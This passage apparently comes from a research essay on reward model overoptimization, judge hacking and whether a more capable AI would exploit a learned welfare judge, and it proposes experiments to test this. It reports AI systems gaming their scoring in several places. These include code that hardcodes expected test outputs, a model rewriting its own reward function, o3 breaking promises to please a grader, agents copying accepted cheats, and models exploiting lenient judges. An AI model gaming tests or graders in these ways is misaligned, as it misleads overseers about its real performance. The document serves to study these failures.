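The constant is the same for every response to a given request, so it cancels out of any comparison between two responses. Developers can therefore put this expression into the usual comparison formula and train the language model directly on people's choices. If β = 0.1 and training has made answer A ten times as likely while leaving B's likelihood unchanged, the implied score difference is 0.1 × ln 10, or about 0.23, which implies about a 56% chance that a person prefers A.

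Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested DPO and two similar methods on Reddit summaries. Their gold score was how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset. With all three methods, this score rose and then fell as optimization continued, and Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. When the penalty was weak, most models performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

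The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, started to overoptimize almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, was more resistant. This seems to conflict with Gao's finding that the optimized model's size hardly mattered. A likely explanation is that DPO uses the same network as both the optimized model and the reward model, so a larger optimized model also means a larger reward model.

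### Retraining on the optimized model's answers

Developers can also retrain the reward model as the optimized model changes, much as Hibbard proposed in 2004. Gao and colleagues used their formula to predict how much this should help. Suppose developers cover a distance d in k equal steps and retrain the reward model before each one. Each step adds (d/k)(a − b·ln(d/k)), so the total is

d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

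Retraining therefore adds b·d·ln k to the gold score. Each round adds less than the last. Going from one round to two adds 0.69 × b·d, and going from three to four adds 0.29 × b·d. This assumes that a and b stay the same in every round and that the distances add up.

In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF. Their gold model had seven billion parameters, their proxies 70 or 160 million, and the optimized model 410 million. In each round, they used the gold model to label new pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions. After the first round, the gold score collapsed beyond a distance of about 200 nats and fell below its starting level. When they restarted from the original model each round, the gold score was still positive at similar distances after four rounds. The improvement slowed after three rounds, roughly as the logarithm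 suggests, and some overoptimization remained in every version they tried.

The best approach was to train each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restart the language model from its original state. Continuing from the previous round's language model worked badly. A better reward model often failed to repair a language model that had already overoptimized, partly because the language model's answers had become too uniform for training to find better ones. This suggests that relearning has to happen before much damage is done. Hibbard's machine would keep learning without going back to its starting point, which is closer to the approach that worked badly.

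Relearning also needs a reliable source of corrections. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) avoids the need for new labels by updating part of the reward model at every training step, using the internal state of the model being optimized. This raised the win rate on a summarization task by 6.3%. But each update treats the answer that the reward model scored highest as better than the one it scored lowest. If an answer scored highest only because the reward model misjudged it, the update reinforces the mistake. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) similarly warns that a reward model and the model it trains can develop the same blind spots as they adapt to each other.

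Another approach is to trust some scores less than others. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), Ono, Ackermann and colleagues use training that compares several answers to the same request, making an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. For each answer, they calculate the smallest change to the reward model's final layer that would move its score to the other side of the average, and they give less weight to answers that need only a tiny change. This reduced overoptimization, and in most of their tests it gave a better gold result than the alternatives. The method cannot help when the reward model is confidently wrong about an answer.

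### How the safe distance grows with the number of comparisons

Gao and colleagues never found a clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one based on a simple selection problem. They imagine a large collection of possible responses whose true quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. Developers have M comparisons between pairs of responses and may move at most K nats from the starting model. Only a fraction p of the responses are suitable for any given request. Aouad and colleagues prove that the average gain can be at most

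σ · √(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM suit the request, and the developers know nothing about responses outside the comparisons. The best of N draws from a normal distribution is at most about √(2 ln N) standard deviations above average, so even perfect use of the comparisons can't do better than that. Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), the comparisons provide no more information to guide further optimization. A constructed example comes within a constant factor of the limit.

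If pM is 1,000, the useful distance is about 7.6 nats and the gain is at most 3.9 standard deviations. With a thousand times as many comparisons, the useful distance is 14.5 nats and the maximum gain is 5.4 standard deviations. Each tenfold increase in data adds only about 2.3 nats to the useful distance. If this holds generally, collecting human judgements is a very expensive way to make strong optimization safe.

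To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and selected the best of up to 8,192 responses. The highest gold score that each proxy could achieve grew almost exactly as √(ln M). For the smallest proxy, this explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A formula using ln M without the square root explained 99.0%, so the evidence is stronger for very slow growth than for this exact form. These fits concern the height of the peak, while the advice about how many nats are safe comes from the theory.

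The theory assumes that comparing some responses reveals nothing about any others, so it leaves out the main advantage of modern reward models, which is that a pretrained language model can generalize from the examples it has seen. Yet the proxies in the experiment were built on pretrained models, and their gains still grew very slowly with data. Pretraining may increase the gains at every amount of data without making them grow much faster as data is added.

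### Accurate judges that make worse rewards

Developers often choose a reward model by its accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons. In Rafailov's experiments, the accuracy of the implied scores was nearly unrelated to the quality of a model's summaries after controlling for model size. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found a more surprising mismatch in reward models that write a verdict in words.

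The researchers used the choices of a model with 32 billion parameters as the gold standard. This model had learned from Reddit votes which of two short stories readers preferred. The researchers then trained smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Some judges reasoned in writing before choosing a story, and others answered immediately. At every size, the judges that reasoned were more accurate on stories written by people.

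When Raychev and colleagues used the judges to train story-writing models, the order usually reversed. In seven of eight matched settings, the model trained with the judge that answered immediately reached the higher peak gold rating. The average advantage was 126 Elo points, which on the usual Elo scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. In five of the eight settings, the advantage was clearly larger than the uncertainty in the ratings.

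The models trained by reasoning judges also lost more points after their peak, an average of 130 by the end of training, compared with 60 for the others. One of them rose to 803 and then fell to 501, below the 542 reached by a model trained by the same kind of judge without any special training.

A judge could become a worse reward as it became more accurate. One reasoning judge agreed with the gold verdict 79.2% of the time after 250 training steps and 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version produced the better writing model. Accuracy on human stories weights all comparisons equally, but a writing model in training keeps producing new kinds of stories, and the judge's mistakes on those matter most.

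The experiment can't show that reasoning itself caused the problem, because the two kinds of judge were also trained differently. Larger judges generally did help, even when they were larger than the model they were training. A weaker KL penalty also helped. The weakest of five settings gave the highest gold rating, which suggests that the stronger penalties stopped the models before they had learned everything useful from the judge.

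The larger writing model peaked sooner, which Gao's experiment would not have predicted. With a reasoning judge of four billion parameters, a writing model of the same size peaked at around step 320, while one with eight billion peaked at around step 130. Gao and colleagues measured distance in nats instead of training steps, so the results don't directly contradict each other. Still, developers who train larger models may have less time to notice that something is going wrong.

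### When the gold score is wrong

A learned gold score makes these experiments practical, but it can also be wrong. In Gao's riddle, the gold model gave "A sponge" a score of 0.48 and gave 0.55 to an answer about a pothole, which best-of-30,000 had selected. Most people would prefer the sponge, so the apparent improvement at very large n was a mistake by the gold model.

Raychev's gold standard has a similar weakness. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the highest-rated version of a model began with the same line. A judge that compares two stories at a time cannot penalize repetition across thousands of them. The gold model also answered immediately, like the judges that seemed to make better rewards, so it may have favored the same kinds of stories as they did. A different language model preferred the stories from those judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons, which is too close to half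 to show whether they were better.

The same pattern appears without a learned gold score. Stiennon and colleagues found it with human judges, and other researchers have found it in tasks where a program can check the answers. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), the reward from a language-model judge kept rising while the proportion of correct answers fell. Training with debate, in which models argue before the judge, brought accuracy to a peak about two percentage points higher than without it and kept it there. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a model that learned to add a different problem to its answer. The reward model graded the added problem and gave perfect scores, while accuracy on the real task fell to almost zero.

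Even with human judges, none of these curves can reveal a target error that the judges share, such as a taste for flattery. The curves start to fall only when the proxy and the gold score disagree, so human welfare could peak much earlier.

The harm in these experiments was also limited to bad text, such as a summary ending in "pls halp", which any reader can see is useless. Under both of Gao's formulas, the gold score falls without limit as d grows, but that extrapolates beyond the range of the data. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they warned that the curves might no longer hold for models that could.

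## Whether a more capable AI would search for the maximum

A reward model's worst errors do harm only if training or the AI itself finds them. Ordinary training is unlikely to, which is why Zhang's team had to scramble a model's text to find high-scoring gibberish. Yudkowsky's objection assumes that a much more capable AI would find such errors anyway, either because training pushes it toward them or because it looks for them itself.

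### Why a wider search could break a good score

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith sets out the argument in an essay on the fragility of value. Suppose a welfare model's scores closely follow true welfare across the futures people could bring about today. A superintelligence could choose from a far larger set, including futures that require technology nobody has yet. If scores and welfare are unrelated across most of that set, the highest-scoring future should be about as good as one picked at random. A random arrangement of matter contains nobody who could be happy. Writers on AI risk call this "extremal Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure becomes unreliable once people use it as a target.

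For example, suppose a welfare model gives one future in a billion a score that is unrelated to its value and higher than any accurate score. An optimizer that uses this model to compare 1,000 random futures has a one-in-a-million chance of finding such a future. An optimizer that uses the same model to compare a trillion will find about 1,000 of them and choose one.

Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, because it needs an explanation of when and why the correlation breaks down. The example assumed that the freak futures exist. If a score's errors are independent, normally distributed noise, a wider search never makes the result worse. Zhang's gibberish shows that the correlation breaks down for two reward models scoring strings of tokens, but nobody has shown the same for a welfare model scoring futures.

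The argument also seems to lead to implausible conclusions about people, since nothing in it applies only to AI. Carlsmith quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who compares moral systems to train lines that share a track through San Francisco and then split toward stations far apart. Two people who want to maximize pleasure might disagree slightly about what perfect pleasure is, and each might find the other's ideal universe nearly worthless. Even reading a book can change someone's values a little, so by this argument nobody could trust their own later self with unlimited power. If that conclusion is wrong, values can be safe to optimize without being exactly right, and a learned welfare model might be close enough, although AI systems differ from people much more than people differ from one another.

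### Ruling out bad actions

In a later essay, Carlsmith responds to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Soares. He grants that slightly wrong values would be disastrous in an AI that optimizes extremely hard for some long-term outcome, but argues that developers should build AIs that follow instructions and refuse dangerous actions. Such an AI uses its concepts to classify actions rather than searching for whatever fits a concept best. Carlsmith thinks an AI needs a less accurate concept of a cat to recognize one in a new photograph than to make the most cat-like image possible.

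Carlsmith's main example is honesty. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and then chooses among the rest on other grounds, without looking for the most honest one. An AI might have a slightly different concept, which Carlsmith calls "schmonesty", and still rule out the same actions in every case that matters. Even if it did look for the most "schmonest" action, there is no particular reason that action would involve seizing power, whereas almost any long-term goal gives an AI a reason to seek power. He has seen arguments that small errors in a goal ruin the outcome, but no similar argument about small errors in the rules for refusing actions.

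Hibbard's machine is the kind of AI that Carlsmith advises against building, because it maximizes happiness. Developers could instead use a welfare model to veto plans that would make people miserable, much like Loosemore's checking code. But an AI pursuing another goal can still find harmful plans that the veto misses. Suppose an AI that wants to make money considers a million plans, half of them harmful, and the veto wrongly passes one harmful plan in 1,000. About 500 harmful plans get through, and if harmful plans tend to be the most profitable, the AI will probably choose one of them. Carlsmith regards this as one of the two biggest problems for his approach, along with giving the AI's constraints the right weight. He thinks both are easier to manage while an AI has few opportunities to seize power.

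### Turner's argument that reward shapes habits

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), AI alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it, so training an AI on a score doesn't necessarily make it want a high score. Suppose a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash in a can. The robot is processing information about trash and cans when the reward arrives, so training strengthens its habits of finding and moving trash. If the robot later learns what the button does, it has a reason not to press it, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of putting trash away.

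Turner argues that even if training selects for whatever gets the most reward, it selects equally strongly for anything that always comes with the reward. If a robot is rewarded for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training can't distinguish a robot that wants reward from one that wants to reach the goal or one that likes red objects. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but it did not produce people who care mainly about that.

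Turner also contrasts a child who cares about working hard with one who cares about his mother's judgement that he is working hard. Only the second child gains anything by fooling her. Turner agrees with Yudkowsky that an AI like the second child would look for its judge's mistakes, and he doubts that developers could train a judge to withstand that search. He proposes avoiding building such an AI. In *Some of my disagreements with List of Lethalities*, he concludes that developers only need a reward that teaches good habits, not one that would be safe to maximize.

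If Turner is right, a modern version of Hibbard's machine might come to care about people directly and would then have no reason to make molecular smileys. But his argument is about the goals of a trained AI, and training is itself an optimizer. The model that wrote Zhang's gibberish didn't need to have a high score as its goal, because training reinforced whatever strings received one. A chatbot can likewise learn to flatter people without having reward as a goal. Turner's view gives a reason to expect that the finished chatbot won't search for more extreme ways to score highly.

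### Systems that plan against a learned critic

Turner limited his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust an AI's behavior directly. Other systems plan by predicting the results of several possible actions, scoring the predictions with a learned critic and choosing the action with the best score. The game-playing program AlphaZero works roughly like this. A discussion titled *When is reward ever the optimization target* cites the writer Gwern's argument that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms.

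A reader of Turner's *Some of my disagreements* argued that developers can't always avoid having an AI search for plans that a learned reward scores highly. The AI has to do this if nobody can demonstrate a task and it can't practise the task for a real reward. Best-of-n sampling is a simple version of this search.

The danger depends on how many plans the AI considers and where they come from. An AI that compares three sensible plans puts little optimization pressure on its critic, unless the part that proposes the plans was trained to score well with the critic. Even an AI whose goal is simply to make diamonds could put pressure on its own concept of a diamond. If it runs thousands of factories and looks for tiny savings, it has to decide how many impurities a diamond can contain, and the cheapest limit may be one that people would reject.

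*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), by the research nonprofit FAR.AI, compares the risks of different training methods. In its terms, the main system is the AI that acts in the world, and a helper is any model that helps train or check the main system, such as a reward model.

| Method | Main system's ability to exploit the helper | Incentive to exploit it | Overall risk |
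|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| AI-assisted supervision, such as debate | Medium | High | High |
| Imitating demonstrations | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitation, extended by consulting copies of the model | High | Low | Medium |
| Tools that only inspect or test the main system | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

These ratings are FAR.AI's subjective judgements. An "incentive" here can come from the training objective alone, so the ranking is compatible with Turner's view. Imitation is safer because the main system gains nothing by fooling a helper, but imitation reaches only about human performance. Hibbard's design belongs in the first row.

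### Changing weights, selecting outputs and revising prompts

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) compares three ways of optimizing against a flawed judge. Developers can change a model's weights through training, select among its outputs, or revise the standing instructions in its prompt. If a judge scores long answers too highly, training makes answers longer, selection keeps the longest ones, and prompt revision adds an instruction to elaborate. In one production system, a revised prompt raised the pass rate on a judge's check of the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the model's precision at identifying defects did not change. The new prompt included the judge's preferred vocabulary.

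Limiting the KL divergence, d, limits how much worse the problem can get. If the judge's errors all lie within a range of width M, optimization can increase its average overestimate by at most

M · √(d/2).

At 0.02 nats, the limit is a tenth of M. Best-of-16 can reach about 1.8 nats, where the limit is 96% of M. At 2 nats the limit equals M, so it rules out nothing. Developers routinely go beyond 2 nats, so they have to rely on serious errors being rare rather than on this guarantee.

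Distance alone also can't show which method is safest. Wahi gives an example with three equally likely outputs, all worthless, where the judge mistakenly gives the second output one point and the others none. Changing their probabilities to 70%, 15% and 15% moves the distribution 0.28 nats and lowers the average score. Changing them instead to 33%, 40% and 27% moves it only 0.013 nats but raises the average score, because the second output becomes more likely.

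A second example, with invented numbers, has five outputs with an average true quality of 0.31. When the judge overrated rare, poor outputs, a flexible optimizer representing weight training raised true quality to 0.67 before it fell to 0.40. Best-of-n reached 0.68 and then fell toward 0.10. A more restricted optimizer, representing prompt revision, couldn't concentrate on the rare outputs and ended at 0.60. But when the judge overrated the most common output, which was worthless, the restricted optimizer ended at 0.04. The example helps explain why a little optimization can produce flattery while gibberish takes an extreme search.

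An advantage of prompts is that people can read them, but a one-line change can have large effects. Developers often combine prompting, selection and training. A prompt can make an exploit more common, selection can then favor it, and training on the selected answers can make it permanent.

### What protects today's systems

A KL limit works well when the starting model almost never produces the exploit. Making an output nearly certain takes a KL divergence of about −ln p nats, where p is the output's original probability. That is 13.8 nats for a one-in-a-million output and 2.3 for a one-in-ten output. A more capable starting model may have learned more about how judges work and may produce exploits more often, and the same KL limit would then give less protection.

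Early stopping requires a trustworthy measure that nobody is optimizing. People can provide one for summaries, but they may not be able to tell whether a complicated economic plan would leave people better off.

New human labels may fix one exploit, but the chatbot may then find another. A chatbot stuck in this cycle may never become useful, but it probably won't be dangerous either. FAR.AI warns that a stronger system might find exploits faster than people can label them, or might learn to fool the labelers. Correction also comes too late if the first serious exploit does permanent harm.

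Carlsmith thinks developers could avoid much of this danger by making an AI more capable only while it has no way to seize power, then testing it thoroughly before giving it more freedom. The new situations it faces might then be fairly similar to those it was trained on. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to be constantly in unfamiliar situations because it would have many more options.

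### Whether the judge can keep up

One reason to expect judges to improve along with the systems they judge is that both can start from the same pretrained models. If training generalizes well enough for an AI to invent new plans, similar training should help another AI assess them. FAR.AI accepts that more capable models are often harder to fool, but expects their worst-case performance to keep lagging behind their average performance.

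Its main evidence comes from Go. Researchers trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The opponent beat a superhuman version of the program 97% of the time. Attacks still worked when KataGo searched much further ahead than it needs to for superhuman play. These results are surprising because Go programs are trained specifically to beat opponents, so Go should be one of the easier settings in which to achieve robustness.

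In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transformed the world, a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. It counted the problem as solved as long as nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

The judge has the harder task because it must avoid every serious error the optimizer could find, and the optimizer needs only one. A judge can still hold up in practice if its errors take too much work to find. Bukharin's adversarial training made them hard enough to find for one kind of search. The evidence on model size is mixed. Larger reward models tolerated more optimization in Gao's experiments, but in Raychev's, quality began to fall after less training when the writing model was larger.

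### How frontier models respond to flawed scoring

Frontier models often exploit flawed scoring in programming tasks, for example by writing code that outputs the answers a test expects without solving the problem. In *2025-era "reward hacking" does not show that reward is the optimization target*, Turner argues that this differs from pursuing reward for its own sake. He cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead its model Claude gradually toward rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in only 8 of 33,000 trials. But Turner now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, partly because language models already know what reward is before reinforcement learning begins.

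One reader suggested a position between the two. OpenAI's o3 seems to aim to "solve the task", but what it treats as a solution is closer to what the scoring accepts than to what people intended. An AI like this could cause many of the same problems without aiming for reward itself.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's behavior depends on what it believes its grader rewards. They trained two copies of the same model, each on a different set of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing tasks no matter what, and the other described a grader that rewards honesty. Each set said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what its grader rewarded. The researchers then gave both copies a task they could finish only by breaking a promise.

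| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

The later version was much more sensitive to the grader's supposed wishes. These were intermediate versions of o3 with no safety training, so the figures don't describe the model that OpenAI released. Højmark and colleagues also found that training another model, gpt-oss-120b, to exploit its scoring made it more responsive to graders in general, with the average shift toward the grader's preference rising from 33 to 86 percentage points.

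Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* separates AIs that aim at reward or selection from those that have only picked up habits, such as writing the expected answers into their code. A habit of cheating on coding tests may be useless against a welfare model, but an AI that tries to work out what its grader rewards could do so with any grader, including a welfare model. Højmark's results are evidence of this more general ability and challenge Turner's expectation that reward will stay a minor concern. They don't show that a model would search for the highest possible score.

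Models can also learn exploits from one another without further training. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked on programming problems that included a faulty test. Correct code failed this test, and the instructions prohibited the tricks needed to pass it.

When they worked alone, 7% of agents using the model GPT-5.6 Luna cheated. In teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat that the system had accepted, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents (34%) who saw a cheat in the record still cheated.

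Sharing discoveries among agents could make a search much more effective. If each of 16 agents independently had a 7% chance of discovering an exploit, the chance that at least one would find it is 1 − 0.93^16, or about 69%. The others could then copy it. A KL limit applied during training wouldn't prevent this, because the agents' weights never change.

Cheating did not always spread. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. Warnings from honest agents also reduced copying. When one agent cheated and nobody had yet accepted the cheat, 61 of 80 teammates copied it without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test, so the results don't show how often such cheating would start or spread in ordinary work.

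A real incident in 2026 looked similar. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, OpenAI agents used exploits that other agents had suggested on a message board. It is unclear how much the board spread the cheating, because agents were unlikely to find the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

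## Experiments that would settle the question

In experiments so far, researchers have optimized chatbot replies, summaries, sketches and code. To test Yudkowsky's objection directly, they would have to search hard for the outcomes that a welfare model scores highest, then check whether people want them. Measuring the model's accuracy on ordinary outcomes is much easier but can't settle the question.

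### What an audit misses

Suppose a language-model judge scores how well off people are in a described outcome, and wrongly gives its highest score to one outcome in a million. Researchers who check 10,000 random outcomes have a 99% chance of missing the error, (1 − 0.000001)^10,000. An optimizer that searches a million random outcomes has about a 63% chance of finding at least one, 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000. The researchers would have to check about three million outcomes to have a 95% chance of finding one. At one minute each, that would take one person 25 working years.

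Small samples contain some information about rare failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) took several hundred requests and estimated the probability p that a language model would give a harmful answer to each, including requests that had not yet produced one. They found that −ln p for the request most likely to get a harmful answer shrinks by roughly the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. If it is 10 for the top request out of 100 and 7 for the top request out of 1,000, it should be about 3.4 for the top request out of 100,000, so p rises from under 0.1% at 1,000 requests to about 3% at 100,000. When they used 900 requests to forecast the result for 90,000, 86% of their forecasts of misuse were within a factor of ten.

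Researchers could make similar forecasts for a welfare judge by recording the size of its errors. But the method relies on later cases being similar, and optimization produces cases unlike those in the sample.

An audit of the judge alone also leaves out how often the optimizer produces each trick. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) taught a small language model to give 14 kinds of empty answer, each at one of three rates. They then trained it on mathematics problems, with a language-model judge supplying the reward. For each kind of empty answer, they multiplied how often the model produced it by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where the model came to exploit the judge, it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The kind the judge accepted most often came first in only six of those runs.

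One judge was 97.9% accurate on ordinary answers and another was 93.3% accurate, but on hard problems the model exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate judge in only one. Without the extra teaching, the model almost never produced empty answers, and it exploited nothing in 300 training steps. A judge can therefore look safe because a weak optimizer hasn't produced the answers that exploit it.

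### A robot that opened the wrong drawer

Before they trust a reward model, developers usually check that it scores successes above failures and that the trained system succeeds more often. *CRITICHACK* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found a case that passed both checks while a harmful error became more common.

Researchers trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that uses camera images to estimate whether a robot has followed its instructions. After training, the robot succeeded more often, but it also more often opened the upper drawer instead. When the researchers rewarded it for completing the task, successes clearly increased, but openings of the upper drawer did not. They then tested the trained systems on a real robot.

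| Reward used in training | Change in successes, simulation | Change in wrong-drawer failures, simulation | Wrong-drawer failures, real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | | | 8.3% |
| Robometer | +10.2 points | +10.9 points | 24.2% |
| True task completion | +13.9 points | +1.6 points | 10.0% |
| Robometer with other drawers reset | +14.1 points | +1.9 points | 10.8% |

Before training, Robometer scored a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. When the failure was opening the wrong drawer, Robometer scored the success higher only 53.9% of the time, barely better than chance. The overall figure didn't show this weakness on the failures that mattered because they made up only about 17% of all failures. Robometer must have ranked successes above the other failures about 91% of the time, since 0.17 × 53.9 + 0.83 × 91 is roughly 85.

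Mild optimization with a KL penalty makes a kind of outcome more common if it scores higher on average than the outcomes it can replace. Robometer's average score was 0.61 for opening the wrong drawer and 0.32 for all attempts, so training should have made that failure more common, even though successes scored slightly higher still. Luo and colleagues applied this rule to nine sets of training runs, making seven of the predictions before training, and all nine were correct. In one block-stacking task, the rule predicted that stacking the wrong block would become more common in one of three arrangements. Training raised the rate of that error from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated it in the other two.

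For the last row of the table, the researchers moved every object that the instruction didn't mention back to its starting position, then had Robometer score new images of the scene. The robot could no longer earn reward by opening the wrong drawer. A welfare model has no equivalent list of irrelevant objects, because almost anything can affect someone's welfare.

Robometer's mistake was also common and visible to anyone watching the robot. The experiment shows that developers need to count each important kind of failure separately. It is weaker evidence about the rare, bizarre outcomes that Yudkowsky had in mind.

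### Why short runs can mislead

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training*, predicted how a chatbot would change if developers altered its reward model. They sampled answers from the current chatbot and scored them with the old and new reward models. For small changes, theory predicts that

change in a feature ≈ κ × covariance(feature, change in score),

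where κ depends on how far training goes. Suppose four answers to the same request have 0, 2, 4 and 6 headings, and the new model raises their scores by 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. The covariance is 0.25, so training should produce more headings. If every score rose by 0.15, the covariance would be zero and the number of headings shouldn't change.

The researchers made their forecasts before 54 training runs that started from six versions of a small language model. They correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecasts agreed across the six versions. Their method explained 82% of the change in headings, lists and length after 200 steps.

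They also predicted which edits would most widen the gap between the score being optimized and a gold score from stronger reward models. The predicted and actual rankings had a correlation of 0.94 between steps 20 and 30, but −0.77 between steps 160 and 200, so the ranking had largely reversed. It did not reverse when they replaced the reward model with any of three better-trained ones. Still, comparing the artificial edits after only 30 steps would have led to the wrong conclusion about step 200. An experiment on welfare judges would therefore have to continue well past the point where the results first looked good.

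### Four experiments and their predictions

On the optimistic view, a judge that understands welfare as well as people do will remain reliable under a hard search for high-scoring outcomes, or will improve faster than the systems optimizing against it. On the pessimistic view, a hard enough search will keep finding outcomes that the judge scores highly but people reject. Four experiments should turn out differently depending on which view is right.

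| Experiment | Optimistic prediction | Pessimistic prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Search with increasing effort for outcomes a welfare judge scores highly, and have people rate the winners | Human ratings rise, then level off | Human ratings rise, then fall, even as the judge's scores keep rising |
| Repeat with larger judges and stronger optimizers | The fall begins later in each generation, even with the strongest optimizer | Stronger optimizers reach the fall just as soon, or sooner |
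| Give the winners to independently trained judges | Other judges give the bad winners low scores | Many bad winners fool the other judges too |
| Retrain the judge on its errors, then search again | Each new error costs many times more to find than the last | The cost stops rising |

### Searching for the best outcome

A simulated town would be a better source of outcomes than written descriptions, because a search over descriptions might improve the prose instead of the lives described. A program would track each resident's health, friendships, work and daily experience, and would describe every town to the judge in the same format. The simulation would have to allow strange possibilities, such as drugging everyone or replacing the residents with simple happy programs, because these are the outcomes that worry pessimists.

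Researchers could select the best of ten towns, then of 1,000, 100,000 and ten million, and finally use a search guided by the judge's scores. People would rate the winners without knowing how much searching had produced them.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* project did something similar in 2026, but it optimized for how much language models preferred one thing to another. When it searched for readable text that a 72-billion-parameter model would prefer, it found a cozy scene with sunlight, fresh bread and laughing children. In contrived choices, models preferred text of this kind to saving a human life. When the project searched over images, the results looked like noise to people, but models described the images as containing kittens, hearts and smiley faces.

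The scene is pleasant, so a human rating of the text alone wouldn't have revealed the problem. Raters would also need to compare the winner with things the judge ranked below it. The project doesn't show how a judge of human welfare would behave, because researchers asked the models about their own preferences.

### Larger judges and stronger optimizers

A larger judge helps only if it improves faster than the optimizer. Suppose quality peaks after a search of 10,000 outcomes, and a judge ten times larger moves the peak to one million. If an optimizer ten times larger needs a tenth as many tries to get the same score, it will reach the new peak after 100,000 tries, ten times as many as before quality started to fall with the smaller pair. If it needs only a thousandth as many, it will reach the peak after 1,000 tries, and the larger judge will not have kept up.

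Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, ran a small version of this comparison on school mathematics. The judges saw a problem and a solution, but not the correct answer. The table shows results for a model with half a billion parameters, which answered 33% of new problems correctly before this training. The middle column is the increase in the share of wrong answers the judge accepted, divided by the largest possible increase.

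| Judge | Increase in wrong answers accepted, as a share of the maximum | Correct answers after 150 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 98% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 82% | 25% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 37% | 33% |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 83% | 11% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 67% | 30% |
| OLMo 2, 1 billion | 99% | 2% |
| OLMo 2, 7 billion | 85% | 21% |

Within each family, the model fooled the larger judge less, as the optimistic view predicts. But the 7-billion-parameter OLMo judge did about as badly as a Llama judge less than half its size, so size alone is a poor guide. Even the best judge did not improve the model's accuracy, and it accepted fluent solutions with simple errors, such as one that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31.

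Every judge but one in the full study was at least as large as the model it trained, and the exception solved problems about as well as its model. The study therefore provides little evidence about an optimizer much more capable than its judge. Wang also couldn't determine whether the judge's own quality or its advantage over the model mattered more.

A judge may also be good at one task and bad at another. *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) tested judges that had to answer a question themselves before seeing another system's answer. When the judge couldn't solve the task, answering first made the results worse in both runs. The judge's ability depended on the task as well as the model, and a larger model was not always better. Likewise, how well a judge assesses ordinary lives may tell us little about how well it assesses simulated minds.

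### Whether other judges make the same mistakes

If judges make independent mistakes, developers can use one to catch another's errors. Suppose each of two other judges accepts 10% of the bad winners. Only 1% will get past both judges if their mistakes are independent, but 10% will if they make the same mistakes, because the second judge will catch nothing the first missed.

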